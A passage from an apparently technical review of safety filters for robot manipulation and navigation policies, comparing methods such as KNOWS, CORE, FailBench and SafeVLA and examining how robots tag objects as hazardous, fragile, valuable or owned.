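Many of the others probably involve parts of the robot outside the gripper's ellipsoid. AEGIS does not constrain the forearm, and a long object in the gripper can stick out of the ellipsoid. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, keeps AEGIS's method of naming the hazard but covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and tracks the hazard if it moves. In simulated scenes where the hazard slid 5 centimetres and stopped, π0.5 collided in 72.8% of episodes without a filter, 42.5% with an adapted AEGIS and 25.3% with the five ellipsoids. On a small real arm, the new filter reduced contact with the hazard from 11 of 16 episodes to 3 of 16.

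Agarwal's system treats the object the VLM names at the start as the hazard for the whole episode, so tracking that object accurately does not help if the VLM chose the wrong one.

### Forbidding everything except the target

Park and colleagues avoid having to choose an obstacle by making every movable object off limits unless the policy is reaching for it. Their filter, KNOWS, identifies the target from the VLA policy's internal attention. A VLA policy has many attention heads, parts of the network that weight some image regions more heavily than others. The team found that one head in π0.5 reliably concentrates on the object the arm is about to approach.

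The software adds up that head's attention on each object over several recent frames and divides the total by the object's visible area, so a large object does not score higher just because it fills more of the image. The highest-scoring object becomes the target only if it leads the next object by a clear margin. Otherwise, the filter treats the entire scene as off limits until the target becomes clear. Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, so the robot can update the target at every step. A separate VLM would be too slow to do this.

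In static scenes, KNOWS completed the task without a collision in an average of 56.8% of episodes, slightly below the 59.4% of the baseline with the true obstacle. When the obstacles moved, KNOWS averaged 55.8%, while the baseline fell to 25.5% because it kept avoiding the place where the obstacle had been. These averages come from the published results for each suite.

Forbidding so much reduces task completion in longer tasks. In the Long suite with an obstacle in the arm's path, the robot completed the task in 35% of episodes with KNOWS, compared with 48% with the baseline and 47% without a filter. The robot also collided more often there with KNOWS than with the baseline, so the extra prohibitions did not make it safer.

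### Prohibitions in the user's own words

Neither a VLM nor an attention head can detect that a particular wine bottle was a wedding present. The user could add "avoid the wine bottle" to the robot's instruction, but a VLA policy may fail to follow it. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, give two examples with π0.5. When they told it not to hit or grasp any object, it still tried to grasp a bowl and repeatedly hit a white box on the way. When they told it to open a drawer without touching anything else, it put a bowl on top of the drawer instead.

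They therefore pass the prohibition to a separate filter. For the forbidden objects, they define a margin

h(s) = d(s) − d_min

where d(s) is the shortest distance from those objects to any part of the arm or anything it is holding, and d_min is 2 centimetres. A negative margin counts as a collision. However, the current margin is not enough, because an arm can be clear of the bottle now and already too close to avoid it. The filter needs the value

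V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

V is the smallest margin the robot will have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, even the best response leads to a collision. Control theorists call this approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

The team trained a neural network to estimate the safety of each action from camera images, the arm's position and the user's sentence. If an action scores too low, the software tries 100 small variations and, from those that score high enough, chooses the one closest to the original. The user can change what is forbidden by changing the sentence, without fitting an ellipsoid or retraining the filter. Unlike AEGIS, this filter has no guarantee, because the network only estimates V.

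#### Safe Grab and Safe Wipe

Both tests use a simulated table with a milk box, a wine bottle and a black book. The user's sentence forbids one or two of these objects, and the robot is allowed to hit the rest. In Safe Grab, the robot must carry a block to a goal region. In Safe Wipe, it must wipe away a patch of dirt, and the score is the fraction removed. A scripted controller ignores the prohibitions, so the robot avoids the forbidden objects only if the filter intervenes.

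The team trained one version of the filter on exact object positions from the simulator and another on camera images. The table gives percentages over 50 scenes per task.

| Filter | Safe Grab: success | Safe Grab: collisions | Safe Wipe: dirt removed | Safe Wipe: collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 76 | 62.0 | 84 |
| Exact positions | 60 | 46 | 8.6 | 48 |
| Camera images | 40 | 46 | 6.4 | 72 |

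Switching from exact positions to images lowered success in Safe Grab by 20 points and raised collisions in Safe Wipe by 24. The team suggests that averaging the image features into a single vector may discard spatial detail. The camera also cannot always show whether the arm is touching an object or passing in front of it.

Even with exact positions, the robot hit a forbidden object in almost half the scenes, so better vision alone would not make this filter safe. Part of the reason may be that one network covers several prohibitions. In Safe Wipe, using a separate filter for each object, also with exact positions, reduced collisions to 18%, compared with 48% for the general filter. The robot left most of the dirt on the table with either kind of filter, and it often jittered in front of a forbidden object without getting past it.

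Another test checked whether the filter responds to the user's words or avoids every object. The team steered the arm towards a forbidden object in one run and a permitted one in another. In Safe Grab, the arm touched the forbidden object in 26% of runs and the permitted one in 74%, so the user's words affected the filter's behaviour. For objects absent from the filter's training data, such as a moka pot, the figures were 52% and 60%, a difference of only four runs if the team again used 50 scenes. A user who forbids an unusual object, which may well be the most valuable one in the room, would therefore get little protection.

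The training used distances from the simulator because VLMs were poor at spotting violations. Tabbara and colleagues showed 11 models 500 images, half of which contained a violation of a stated prohibition. The most accurate model overall, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56.4% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 recognised 52.8%.

Speed is another obstacle to using the filter on a real robot. Choosing among the variations takes about 220 milliseconds per step, but the controller's limit is 50. This delay is workable in simulation, which pauses until the choice is made, but not on a moving arm. Executing the network's own safe action takes 43 milliseconds but usually completes somewhat less of the task.

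### Forbidden zones for mobile robots

A robot that enters an unfamiliar building may meet hazards that no user has mentioned. Ravichandran and colleagues therefore give the VLM in CORE, their system for mobile robots, only general guidelines. It answers in predicates, short expressions that combine an object or surface with a spatial relation. There are four relations:

- ON marks a surface, such as a floor or a lawn, as safe or unsafe to drive on.
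- NEAR marks a solid object that the robot could hit.
- AROUND marks the area surrounding a hazard or a person.
- BETWEEN marks the gaps in an arrangement such as a row of traffic cones.

For a corridor with a wet-floor sign, the VLM should list ON(floor) as safe and AROUND(wet_floor_sign) as unsafe. SAM 3 finds the floor and the sign in the image, and the software turns each predicate into a set of pixels. For AROUND it widens the object's mask, and for BETWEEN it fills in the space that the objects enclose. It then combines the sets:

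safe area = all safe sets − all unsafe sets

The depth readings transfer this area to a map with 20-centimetre cells. Each cell keeps a count of the safe and unsafe points that have landed in it, and its probability of being safe is

P(safe) = safe points / (safe points + unsafe points)

A cell with 12 safe and 18 unsafe points has a 0.4 probability of being safe, below the 0.5 threshold, so CORE's control barrier function keeps the robot out.

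The counts reduce the effect of a single false tag, but they also delay the correction of a missed one. If each image adds the same number of points and the VLM misses the sign once, the software needs two correct detections to close the cell, and there may not be time for both. CORE uses measurements only from 3 to 7 metres away, and the robot crosses that range in about 11 seconds at its top speed of 0.35 metres per second. Each VLM call takes about 4.4 seconds, so there is time for two or three calls.

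#### Preventing unsafe trips and allowing safe ones

Ravichandran and colleagues tested CORE in a simulated warehouse, hospital and outdoor area. A controller steered the robot towards a violation in six unsafe tasks, such as crossing a row of cones or driving close to a forklift, and along an acceptable route in six safe ones. The team ran each task five times, then tried a smaller set on Spot, a four-legged robot.

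| Method | Safe tasks completed | Unsafe tasks prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 100% | 96.6% |
| CORE | 96.6% | 93.3% |
| Language model writes rules before the trip | 93.3% | 16.6% |
| Collision avoidance only | 100% | 0% |
| CORE on Spot | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Collision avoidance only on Spot | 100% | 0% |

In simulation, CORE succeeded in 57 of 60 runs, two fewer than the version with correct rules. Most of its advantage came from seeing the scene. The language model that wrote rules before the trip produced generic ones, such as avoiding hazard indicators, which helped only with obvious signs. But the hazards in the test are fairly clear, and five repetitions of a task provide little evidence about other hazards.

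CORE's failures include missed and false tags. In one hospital run, the VLM listed a bin and a table but not the wet-floor sign visible in the image. On Spot, an overly cautious set of predicates once blocked a safe route. In simulation, errors in the depth data produced false obstacles.

Asking the VLM to explain its reasoning before it answered reduced both kinds of tagging error. On 100 test images, it gave the right safe predicates 91% of the time and the right unsafe ones 85% of the time. Without the explanation, these figures fell to 61% and 77%. The larger drop was in the safe predicates, so leaving out the explanation would mainly have restricted the robot's movement.

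The team also calculated that at least 90% of trips would avoid undetected hazards, assuming that the VLM misses a hazard 25% of the time and that each miss is independent. If the VLM instead misses the same signs in every image, they calculate that the guarantee drops to 75%. They also assumed that each VLM call takes about 3 seconds, which is less than the average they measured.

### Missed tags and false tags

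A false tag does more harm under a hard limit than under a contact cost, because the task becomes impossible if a wrongly forbidden cardboard box blocks the only route. An object that should have been tagged but wasn't is unprotected under either approach, but with a hard limit people can easily mistake the guarantee about tagged objects for a guarantee about the whole scene.

Designers also have to decide what the robot does when no command satisfies every limit. KNOWS stops the robot, while Agarwal's filter executes the policy's original command and so gives no protection in these cases. Stopping is clearly better beside a stove knob, but it seems excessive beside a soft toy that the software has marked as off limits by mistake. These filters cannot treat the two cases differently because they do not record why an object is off limits.

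Users and VLMs tend to miss different off-limits objects. The user knows which bottle was a wedding present but may forget to mention the stove knob, and the filter of Tabbara and colleagues lets the robot hit anything the user leaves out. A VLM can detect a wet-floor sign that the user has never seen, but it has no access to family history. Forbidding every object that either the user or the VLM flags would reduce missed tags but add false ones. If a VLM wrongly forbids 5% of harmless objects, independently of each other, then in a cluttered scene with ten such objects the chance of at least one false prohibition is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

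## What an object is worth: value labels and the cost of a failure

A robot that assigns a cost to touching a precious object, instead of forbidding contact, needs an estimate of the object's value. A camera image shows little of what determines that value.

Suppose two identical white mugs stand on the counter. The user bought one last year, and their flatmate inherited the other from a grandmother. The mugs are equally fragile, but they have different owners and histories, which matter if the robot breaks one.

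| | Bought mug | Inherited mug | Where the robot could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market price | $8 | $8 | Sales of similar mugs |
| Replaceability | Shops still sell it | No copy would do | Shops, or the owner |
| Sentimental value | None | High | The owner |
| Ownership | User | Flatmate | Watching who uses it, or asking |

Ownership determines who bears the loss and who can permit the risk, but it does not change the size of the loss. A user can tell the robot to push aside a mug they bought, but has no right to risk a flatmate's mug.

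Objects with sentimental value often look ordinary. *Deco* (2026) describes interviews with nine adults about possessions that mattered to them, and gives a plush toy and a souvenir cup as examples. A sample record in *A Systematic Benchmark for Evaluating Multimodal Personalized Reasoning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a toy robot that its owner made from a plastic bottle, fabric scraps and cardboard tubes. The owner panicked when its head came off in a fall. A VLM judging by appearance could easily mistake the toy for rubbish.

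### Planning for a dropped object

*Failing Gracefully*, by Nguyen and colleagues, deals with the harm a robot does when it breaks down. It assumes that some failures are unavoidable, such as a gripper suddenly dropping a bottle, and looks for a path on which a failure would do little damage. The formula treats the robot's body, the object it carries and any contents as separate sources of harm. The planner minimises

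Σ over t of [ V(x_t, x_t−1) + w × Σ P_t(x_t, e, r | failure) × S(e, r) ]

Here V is the cost of moving from one position to the next. P_t is the chance that part r of the robot harms object e if a failure happens at step t, and S is the severity of that harm. The inner sum covers every pair of r and e, and w weights safety relative to efficiency. Severity depends on the pair because spilling hot coffee on someone is worse than spilling iced water. The formula leaves out how likely the robot is to fail.

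To estimate P_t for a dropped object, the software draws a box around the carried object and another around the object it might hit. It then compares their footprints as seen from above:

P = max( overlap / carried object's footprint, overlap / other object's footprint )

The result is 0 if the carried object is entirely below the other one. For example, a mug with an 8 by 8 centimetre footprint covers 64 square centimetres. If half of it is over a laptop, the overlap is 32 square centimetres and P is 0.5. With a severity of 10, that position adds 5 to the safety cost. Moving the mug 4 centimetres away from the laptop reduces the cost to 0.

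This calculation ignores bouncing, rolling and splashing. It also gives a fall of 5 centimetres the same probability and severity as one of 50.

The formula also leaves out harm to the object the robot is carrying, because it counts only harm to the robot's surroundings. If the robot carries the inherited mug over a bare stone floor, the safety cost is close to 0, although a drop would destroy the mug. A planner for valuable objects would need another term for damage to the carried object, so that it favours carrying the object low or over a soft surface.

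### Four trajectories in FailBench

To study such failures, Nguyen and colleagues built FailBench, a simulator with household scenes, common motion planners, and models of a wheeled robot, a fixed arm and a wheeled robot with an arm. It includes 19 types of failure in the motors, sensors, gripper and power supply, such as a locked joint, a drifting sensor or a weakening grip. A researcher can trigger a failure at any point in a movement and set its severity from minor to critical. FailBench then records where the robot or a dropped object makes contact and with how much force, but it does not determine whether anything breaks.

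The team compared four trajectories for an arm that picks up one object and places it on another. They set the severities by hand to 10 for red objects and 2 for white ones, and used w = 1. They simulated each trajectory 60 times, with a 25% chance that the arm would drop the object at a random moment.

| Trajectory | Motion cost | Predicted safety cost | Total cost | Average harm in simulation |
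|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.567 | 0.347 | 1.914 | 3.33 |
| 2 | 1.280 | 0.430 | 1.710 | 5.60 |
| 3 | 1.359 | 0.363 | 1.722 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1.958 | 0.236 | 2.194 | 0.27 |

The planner would choose trajectory 2, which has the lowest total cost but did the most harm in simulation. Trajectory 3 has a total cost less than 1% higher and did 93% less harm. The predictions are correct about which trajectory is safest and which is most harmful, but the predicted harm is slightly lower for trajectory 1 than for trajectory 3, although trajectory 1 did about eight times as much harm.

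The simulated figures are uncertain, because 60 runs with a 25% failure rate give only about 15 drops per trajectory. They also seem to be on a different scale from the predictions. If each of 15 drops hit one red object once, the average over 60 runs would be 15 × 10 / 60 = 2.5. The figure for trajectory 2 is 5.60, so the software may have counted repeated contacts, or the average may cover only the runs with a drop.

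A small increase in the weight w would change which trajectory is chosen. Trajectory 3 has the lowest total cost at w = 1.2, and trajectory 4 does when w is above about 4.7. Multiplying every severity by 1.2 has the same effect as raising w to 1.2, so value labels, like fragility scores, need the right scale as well as the right order.

Nguyen and colleagues assume that the robot already knows what each object is, what it is made of and how vulnerable it is. They acknowledge that this knowledge is rarely available, and they suggest, but do not test, that VLMs could in future estimate severity from images, including an object's "estimated significance".

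Value is the least tested of the three tags. Researchers have tested fragility labels against human comparisons and measured how often filters keep a robot away from forbidden objects. Most of the evidence on value comes from online shopping and from robots that look for people's belongings.

### Estimating a price from a photograph

The largest test of price estimates is in *LLP* (Wang, You and colleagues, 2025), which describes a pricing system for Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The test used 72,561 listings and measured how often each method came within 20% of the seller's listing price.

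| Method | Within 20% |
|---|---|
| Neural network, images only | 15.1% |
| Language model, item description only | 17.4% |
| Earlier system, matching brand, model and similar attributes | 36.6% |
| Language model, with similar recent listings | 49.2% |
| Full system, with similar listings and further training | 54.6% |

Looking up similar items helped much more than having a photograph or a general-purpose language model. The full system did better on standardised products such as smartphones (65.2%) than on other goods (47.8%), for which close matches are harder to find. Condition also affects price in ways that a camera may miss. The system valued an iPhone 16 at $840 with 95% battery health and at $653 with a dead battery.

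A household robot could identify a phone on the counter and look up its price, but it may find no matching listing for a handmade vase. Listing prices are also an imperfect measure of value. Wang and colleagues attributed about 40% of the system's failures to sellers' personal pricing preferences, such as asking less for a quick sale.

Ranking objects by price is also difficult for VLMs. *Do Transaction Prices Reflect Visual Preference?* (2026) used 335 pairs of items whose price order agreed with human preferences. When shown both items, GPT-5.6 Sol recovered the order in 62.1% of pairs. Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, recovered it in 8.4% because it strongly favoured whichever item came earlier in the dataset's order.

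An object's surroundings can also change a model's estimate of its price. Lee (2026), in *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, photographed a $2.43 necklace lying flat and worn in three settings. The table gives four models' average estimates (geometric means) for two of the photographs.

| Model | Lying flat | Worn with formal clothes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $18.90 | about $62 | 3.30 |
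| GPT-5.6 | $31.00 | $60.90 | 1.96 |
| Grok 4.5 | $33.10 | $61.90 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3 | $45.50 | $103.90 | 2.28 |

The flat photograph led to estimates of 8 to 19 times the receipt price. Lee notes that these may be reasonable given the picture, since such a necklace could plausibly sell for $15 to $40 in a shop. The differences between photographs are harder to defend because they all showed the same necklace. When the models were told to ignore clothing and setting, these differences clearly shrank only for Claude Fable 5, whose estimate from the formal photograph was still 2.6 times its estimate for the necklace worn in a recycling yard.

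If an object's surroundings have a similar effect in kitchens, a VLM might assign a mug a higher value in a glass cabinet than beside the sink. This is a guess, because Lee tested only one necklace, in about ten sessions per model and photograph. But an error of this size would matter to a planner like Nguyen and colleagues', which chooses a different trajectory when the severities rise by 20%.

### Inferring who owns an object

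Ownership is even less visible than price. *Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called COIN on 34 objects in a simulated home with a father, a mother and a son. COIN gives GPT-4o the family members' roles, records of who has used each object, and information about nearby and similar objects. GPT-4o scores each person from 0 to 1 as a possible owner.

COIN uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask a question. This method sets a score cutoff using objects whose owners are already known. The cutoff is low enough that the true owner's score should reach it at least 80% of the time. Everyone whose score reaches the cutoff remains a candidate, and COIN asks about the objects with the most uncertain scores. For shared objects, the calibration uses only the highest-scoring owner, so the guarantee covers one owner of a couple's vase but not necessarily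 both.

The table shows how often each method identified exactly the right owner or owners.

| Method | Correct | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, object's features and location | 18.2% | 0 |
| Most recent user | 58.8% | 0 |
| Most frequent user | 64.7% | 0 |
| COIN without questions | 57.4% | 0 |
| COIN without usage records | 98.8% | 32.5 |
| COIN | 98.8% | 28.4 |

Features and location alone did little better than a random guess, which would be right about 14% of the time if all seven possible sets of owners were equally likely. COIN's high accuracy came mainly from asking questions. It asked about most of the 34 objects, and without questions it did worse than naming the most frequent user. The usage records reduced the number of questions by only about four.

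*COOL* (Huber, Hammele and Pirk, 2026) instead infers ownership from observation. The robot records who uses which object and treats drinking from a mug as stronger evidence of ownership than holding it. COOL answered 84% of 30 ownership questions correctly after processing three hours of a sitcom. In a synthetic office test, it answered all ownership questions correctly with its interaction records and 33% without them.

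Watching who uses an object works less well for identifying the owner of an heirloom. If the flatmate keeps the inherited mug on a shelf and never drinks from it, the robot has no interactions to learn from. If a guest borrows it, the only evidence suggests that the guest owns it. Even identifying the owner correctly does not show how much they would mind losing the mug.

### Asking the owner or judging by appearance

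The main reason to ask the owner is that they know what makes the inherited mug special. People can also state a rule without putting a price on anything. In *Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (2024), one user says the robot should never operate the stove. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised manipulation, includes preferences such as keeping away from a wine bottle. Such a rule protects the bottle regardless of the robot's estimate of its value.

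Asking the owner what objects are worth takes effort. At COIN's rate, a home with 1,000 objects would require about 835 questions, and the owner may be out when the robot needs an answer. Estimates based on appearance or price lookups are available immediately, even for an object that arrived that morning. If they overvalue a cheap necklace, the robot only takes a detour. But they are likely to undervalue homemade toys and inherited mugs, and those mistakes can be irreversible.

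Good timing can make questions less of a burden. In *EgoAsk*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) had 18 people tidy objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. The participants either volunteered information to the robot or answered its questions during or after the task. They found it easier to work out what the robot still needed to know when it asked questions, and 11 of the 18 liked questions during the task best, although overall workload did not differ significantly. The participants only imagined that the objects were theirs, so none of their own valuables were at risk.

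A robot does not have to ask about everything, because a question is useful only if the answer could change its path. In an invented example, brushing past a mug has a 10% chance of breaking it. There is a 95% chance that it is an ordinary $8 mug and a 5% chance that it is an heirloom whose loss the owner would put at $500. The expected loss is

0.1 × (0.95 × $8 + 0.05 × $500) = $3.26

If a detour costs the equivalent of $2, the robot should take it when it can't ask about the mug. If it can first ask the owner whether the mug is an heirloom, it can brush past an ordinary mug at an expected loss of $0.80 and take the detour only for an heirloom. The average cost is then 0.95 × $0.80 + 0.05 × $2 = $0.86, so asking saves $1.14, less the cost of interrupting the owner. If the detour costs only $0.50, the robot should take it whatever the answer, so it has no reason to ask.

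The saving grows if the robot stores the answer and passes the mug every day. To reuse the answer, the robot has to identify which of the two white mugs it was about, even after someone has washed both and put them back in a different order. Huber and colleagues suggest visible name labels as an extra cue to ownership. A sticker under the mug would help only if the robot could see it.

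## SafeVLA: object lists and simulator labels as training costs

A simulator records the category and position of every object and registers each contact, so software can tag objects without a detector, a VLM or an owner's help. In SafeVLA, Zhang and colleagues use these records to train a VLA policy to avoid contacts that the simulator marks as unsafe. Only training and scoring require the tags. The trained policy receives an instruction and images from two cameras, and has to recognise from the images what to avoid.

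SafeVLA starts from SPOC, a policy that learned to navigate and pick things up by imitating expert demonstrations. At each step, the policy chooses one of 20 actions for a mobile robot with an arm, such as moving the base 20 centimetres or the arm 2 centimetres. SafeVLA then trains it further by trial and error in simulated houses, for 15 to 25 million steps depending on the task.

### Reward, cost and multiplier

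Zhang and colleagues set up the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. The constrained version adds a safety cost and a limit on it. The formulas use these symbols:

- π_θ is the policy, and θ stands for the parameters of its neural network.
- J_R(θ) is the policy's expected total reward, which it earns by completing the instructed task.
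- c_t is the safety cost at step t, added up over five rules.
- J_C(θ) is the expected cumulative cost of an episode.
- b is the limit on J_C.

The aim is to

maximise J_R(θ), subject to J_C(θ) ≤ b

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises a single quantity, so the team uses the Lagrangian method to combine the two. A multiplier λ sets how much reward the policy should give up to avoid one unit of cost:

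L(θ, λ) = J_R(θ) − λ × (J_C(θ) − b), with λ ≥ 0

Training alternates between changing θ to raise L and adjusting the multiplier:

new λ = λ + α × (J_C(θ) − b)

The step size α is 0.035, and λ starts at 0.001. When the software updates θ, it weights reward by 1/(1 + λ) and cost by λ/(1 + λ), so at first it optimizes almost entirely for reward.

Suppose the limit is 2.3 and the policy's average cost is 12.3. Each update raises the multiplier λ by 0.035 × 10, or 0.35, and after three updates cost has slightly more weight than reward. If the average cost later drops to 1.3, each update lowers λ by only 0.035. λ therefore rises quickly while the robot is far over the limit and falls slowly once it is under. In training, the average cost usually fell below the limit within about a million steps, and the success rate then kept improving gradually.

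The limit of 2.3 is realistic, since the example command in SafeVLA's published code uses 2.32 for a navigation task. SafeVLA sets the limit, b, to 20% of the cost of FLaRe, a policy that also starts from SPOC but is trained only for task success. The robot must therefore be much safer than one trained without regard to safety, but it may still be less safe than a household would accept.

### How the rules define "dangerous" and "fragile"

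At every step, software checks five rules and adds 1 to the cost for each one the robot breaks. Two of the rules concern kinds of objects.

The "dangerous equipment" rule applies when the robot touches a listed object and the object's state has changed. The appendix gives the list only as examples in a comment, "Gas, handsaw, grenade, arrow etc.", although the written definition also mentions active stovetops and exposed wiring. Zhang and colleagues count collisions with a pitchfork, a harpoon and a cooler as violations in their demonstration videos. These examples don't make clear whether a kitchen knife is on the list, or why a cooler is.

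The written definition prohibits any interaction with dangerous equipment, but the pseudocode assigns a cost only when something changes state. An arm that rests on a hot stovetop without moving or switching anything might therefore incur no cost. The pseudocode also has no exemption for the target object, so a robot asked for the handsaw can succeed only by breaking the rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they apply the same constraints whatever the instruction.

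The "fragile collection" rule is meant to penalise damage to fragile things near the object the robot is handling. In the pseudocode, however, no object has a fragile tag. The software groups all movable objects that stand close together, using a density threshold and a quantity threshold. If any object in a group has changed state and the robot is touching it, the step counts as unsafe. The appendix gives no value for either threshold.

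As written, this rule protects crowded objects whatever they are made of, so a heap of cushions could count as a fragile collection but a wine glass alone on a table could not. In one of the team's examples, the robot bumps into a cart and disturbs a radio, some paper and a webcam. The team uses GPT-4 to classify recorded incidents, and its output describes this one as damage to "nearby fragile items".

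Crowding still matters for safety, because an object pushed in a dense group is likely to hit another. But the rule doesn't help the robot choose between the bear and the glass when both are in the same group.

The other three rules depend on the situation more than on the type of object:

- "Corner" applies to collisions in places with little reachable floor around the robot.
- "Blind spot" applies when the robot hits something that it saw earlier but that is no longer in view.
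- "Critical point" protects precariously placed objects. The simulator gives every object a tiny push, notes which ones move, and puts them all back. If the robot then disturbs one of the unstable objects, it breaks the rule.

### One price for every violation

Every violation adds a cost of 1, so a collision with a cooler counts the same as a collision with a gas canister. A step has a higher cost only if it breaks several rules at once. In one of the team's videos, the robot turns while pressed against a harpoon, which breaks both the "dangerous equipment" and "critical point" rules, for a cost of 2.

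Zhang and colleagues defend the equal costs as a clear baseline, because severity depends on context. They note that breaking glassware in a laboratory has worse consequences than dropping a cup at home. The method also works with other values, so a designer could replace each 1 with an object-specific contact cost, but the team leaves this to future work.

Equal costs matter more because all five rules share one limit. Once the total cost is below the limit b, the multiplier λ starts to fall, whatever violations remain. With a limit of 2.3, a policy that averages two harmless bumps per episode and one that averages two collisions with gas canisters are equally acceptable. A separate limit and multiplier for dangerous equipment would prevent this. The first version of the paper defines a limit for each type of cost, but its two types do not distinguish dangerous equipment from other objects.

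Another difficulty is that some costs arrive late. Three of the rules ("blind spot", "fragile collection" and "critical point") depend on a sequence of events, and the software adds the cost only at the last step. If the robot bumps a table and a vase falls off 20 steps later, the cost arrives while the robot is doing something else. With the team's training settings, that cost has only about 29% as much direct influence on the bump as on the robot's action when the vase falls. The learner's prediction of future costs can partly compensate, but Zhang and colleagues list better ways to link costs to the actions that caused them as future work.

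### Results on Safety-CHORES

The team trained and tested SafeVLA on Safety-CHORES, a benchmark they built by adding safety costs to existing household tasks. The benchmark uses 150,000 computer-generated houses and a library of more than 800,000 3D objects. The policy probably encountered less variety than the library's size suggests, because the download in the team's published instructions has only about 39,700 objects.

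In Safety-ObjNav the robot has to find an object, in Safety-PickUp it has to pick up one that is already in view, and in Safety-Fetch it has to find an object and pick it up. Each task has 171 to 200 test scenes in houses not used in training, and episodes last at most 600 steps. The table gives the success rate and then the average cumulative cost. The last column shows results for a version of FLaRe that subtracts a fixed penalty of 1 from the reward for each unit of cost.

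| Task | SafeVLA | FLaRe | FLaRe with fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-ObjNav | 86.5% / 1.854 | 82.2% / 12.356 | 75.0% / 4.755 |
| Safety-PickUp | 92.8% / 0.372 | 91.2% / 7.076 | 91.8% / 7.496 |
| Safety-Fetch | 63.7% / 8.084 | 60.5% / 43.364 | 45.0% / 18.190 |

SafeVLA had a much lower cost than FLaRe on every task and a slightly higher success rate. It also did better than a fixed penalty on both measures. A fixed penalty is hard to set. If success earns 1 point and each violation loses 1, a robot that completes the task with two violations scores lower than one that never moves. The Lagrangian method adjusts the penalty for violations until the robot's cost is near the limit.

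SafeVLA's headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. This matches the drop in the sum of the three task costs, from 62.796 for FLaRe to 10.310 for SafeVLA. Safety-Fetch accounts for 69% of FLaRe's sum, so the figure mostly reflects that task. The average of the three tasks' separate reductions is 87.0%.

A second table in the paper gives SafeVLA's cost on Safety-Fetch as 8.984 instead of 8.084. The first version of the paper splits the cost into two parts, which shows where the difference lies: the cost of disturbing objects is 0.154 in one table and 1.054 in the other. The higher figure is more plausible, because this part of the cost stayed between 0.84 and 1.17 when the team changed the appearance of the scenes. It would lower the headline reduction only to 82.1%. But 20% of FLaRe's cost on this task is about 8.67, so with the higher figure SafeVLA would slightly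 exceed its own limit. (The first version also gives two costs for Safety-PickUp, 0.372 and 1.196. Using the higher figure for both tasks puts the reduction at 80.8%.)

FLaRe had many very bad episodes, which an average can obscure. A robot that gets stuck against furniture incurs a cost at every step, so FLaRe's failed episodes had much higher costs than its successful ones. In what the team calls extreme failures, its average cost was 71.68, compared with 2.20 for SafeVLA. SafeVLA's costs were similar whether or not it completed the task.

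### Most of the improvement is in corners and blind spots

Zhang and colleagues also break the cost down by rule, which provides the most direct evidence about object tags. The totals in this breakdown are close to those for Safety-ObjNav.

| Rule | SPOC | FLaRe | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | 7.451 | 7.790 | 0.535 |
| Blind spot | 5.050 | 3.730 | 1.090 |
| Dangerous equipment | 0.218 | 0.020 | 0.065 |
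| Fragile collection | 0.208 | 0.250 | 0.025 |
| Critical point | 0.350 | 0.220 | 0.055 |
| Total | 13.279 | 12.010 | 1.770 |

Corners and blind spots account for about 97% of the reduction in safety cost from FLaRe to SafeVLA, and the two object-based rules together account for less than 2%. SafeVLA mainly learned to avoid bumping into its surroundings. This is useful, but it is little evidence of whether the policy can distinguish dangerous objects, such as a handsaw, from harmless ones, such as a hairbrush.

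Violations of the "fragile collection" rule fell by 90%, but violations of the "dangerous equipment" rule were more than three times as frequent as with FLaRe. According to the text, costs were lower in every category, which is true compared with SPOC but not with FLaRe. The numbers are small, however. If the breakdown covers the 200 test scenes of Safety-ObjNav, SafeVLA broke the dangerous equipment rule 13 times and FLaRe 4 times. A robot dragging a pitchfork for 13 steps could account for all 13 violations.

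The shared limit may explain this. Violations involving dangerous equipment make up a tiny part of the total, so the policy can get below the limit just by avoiding corners and blind spots. Giving the equipment violations a weight of 100 would change that, and would be closer to how most people would rank a disturbed gas canister against a scraped wall.

The headline costs may also not measure the five rules at all. The first version of the paper reports the same totals for all three tasks but defines the costs differently. The robot gets a cost of 1 for disturbing one object or 2 for disturbing more, plus 1 if it hits something that could damage its own hardware. For Safety-ObjNav, these parts are 0.156 and 1.698, which add up to exactly 1.854. The cost of disturbing objects doesn't depend on what they are, so it needs no tag for danger or fragility.

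### Risky scenes and unfamiliar ones

The policy can learn from a cost only if the robot incurs it often enough during training. Zhang and colleagues therefore include scenes likely to provoke unsafe behaviour. When they trained without these scenes, the average cost was 5.01 instead of 1.854. That is still well below FLaRe's 12.356, so the constraint helped even without them. But more than a quarter of the total improvement over FLaRe depended on including them. Such scenes may matter most for teaching the robot to avoid listed hazards, because it rarely touches them.

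The team next changed the wall and floor colours, the lighting, and the object materials. The table adds the two parts of the cost from the paper's first version.

| Change | Safety-ObjNav | Safety-PickUp | Safety-Fetch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.854 | 0.372 or 1.196 | 8.084 or 8.984 |
| Colour | 3.095 | 1.816 | 15.337 |
| Light | 2.490 | 0.687 | 8.516 |
| Material | 2.983 | 0.638 | 8.244 |
| All three | 3.212 | 0.406 | 12.496 |

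Costs stayed far below those of FLaRe in unchanged scenes, but new colours raised the cost on Safety-Fetch by at least 70%. That is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that SafeVLA consistently maintained its original safety. On two of the tasks, changing colour alone raised costs more than making all three changes together. This is implausible as a real effect and suggests that a few bad episodes can shift these averages a lot.

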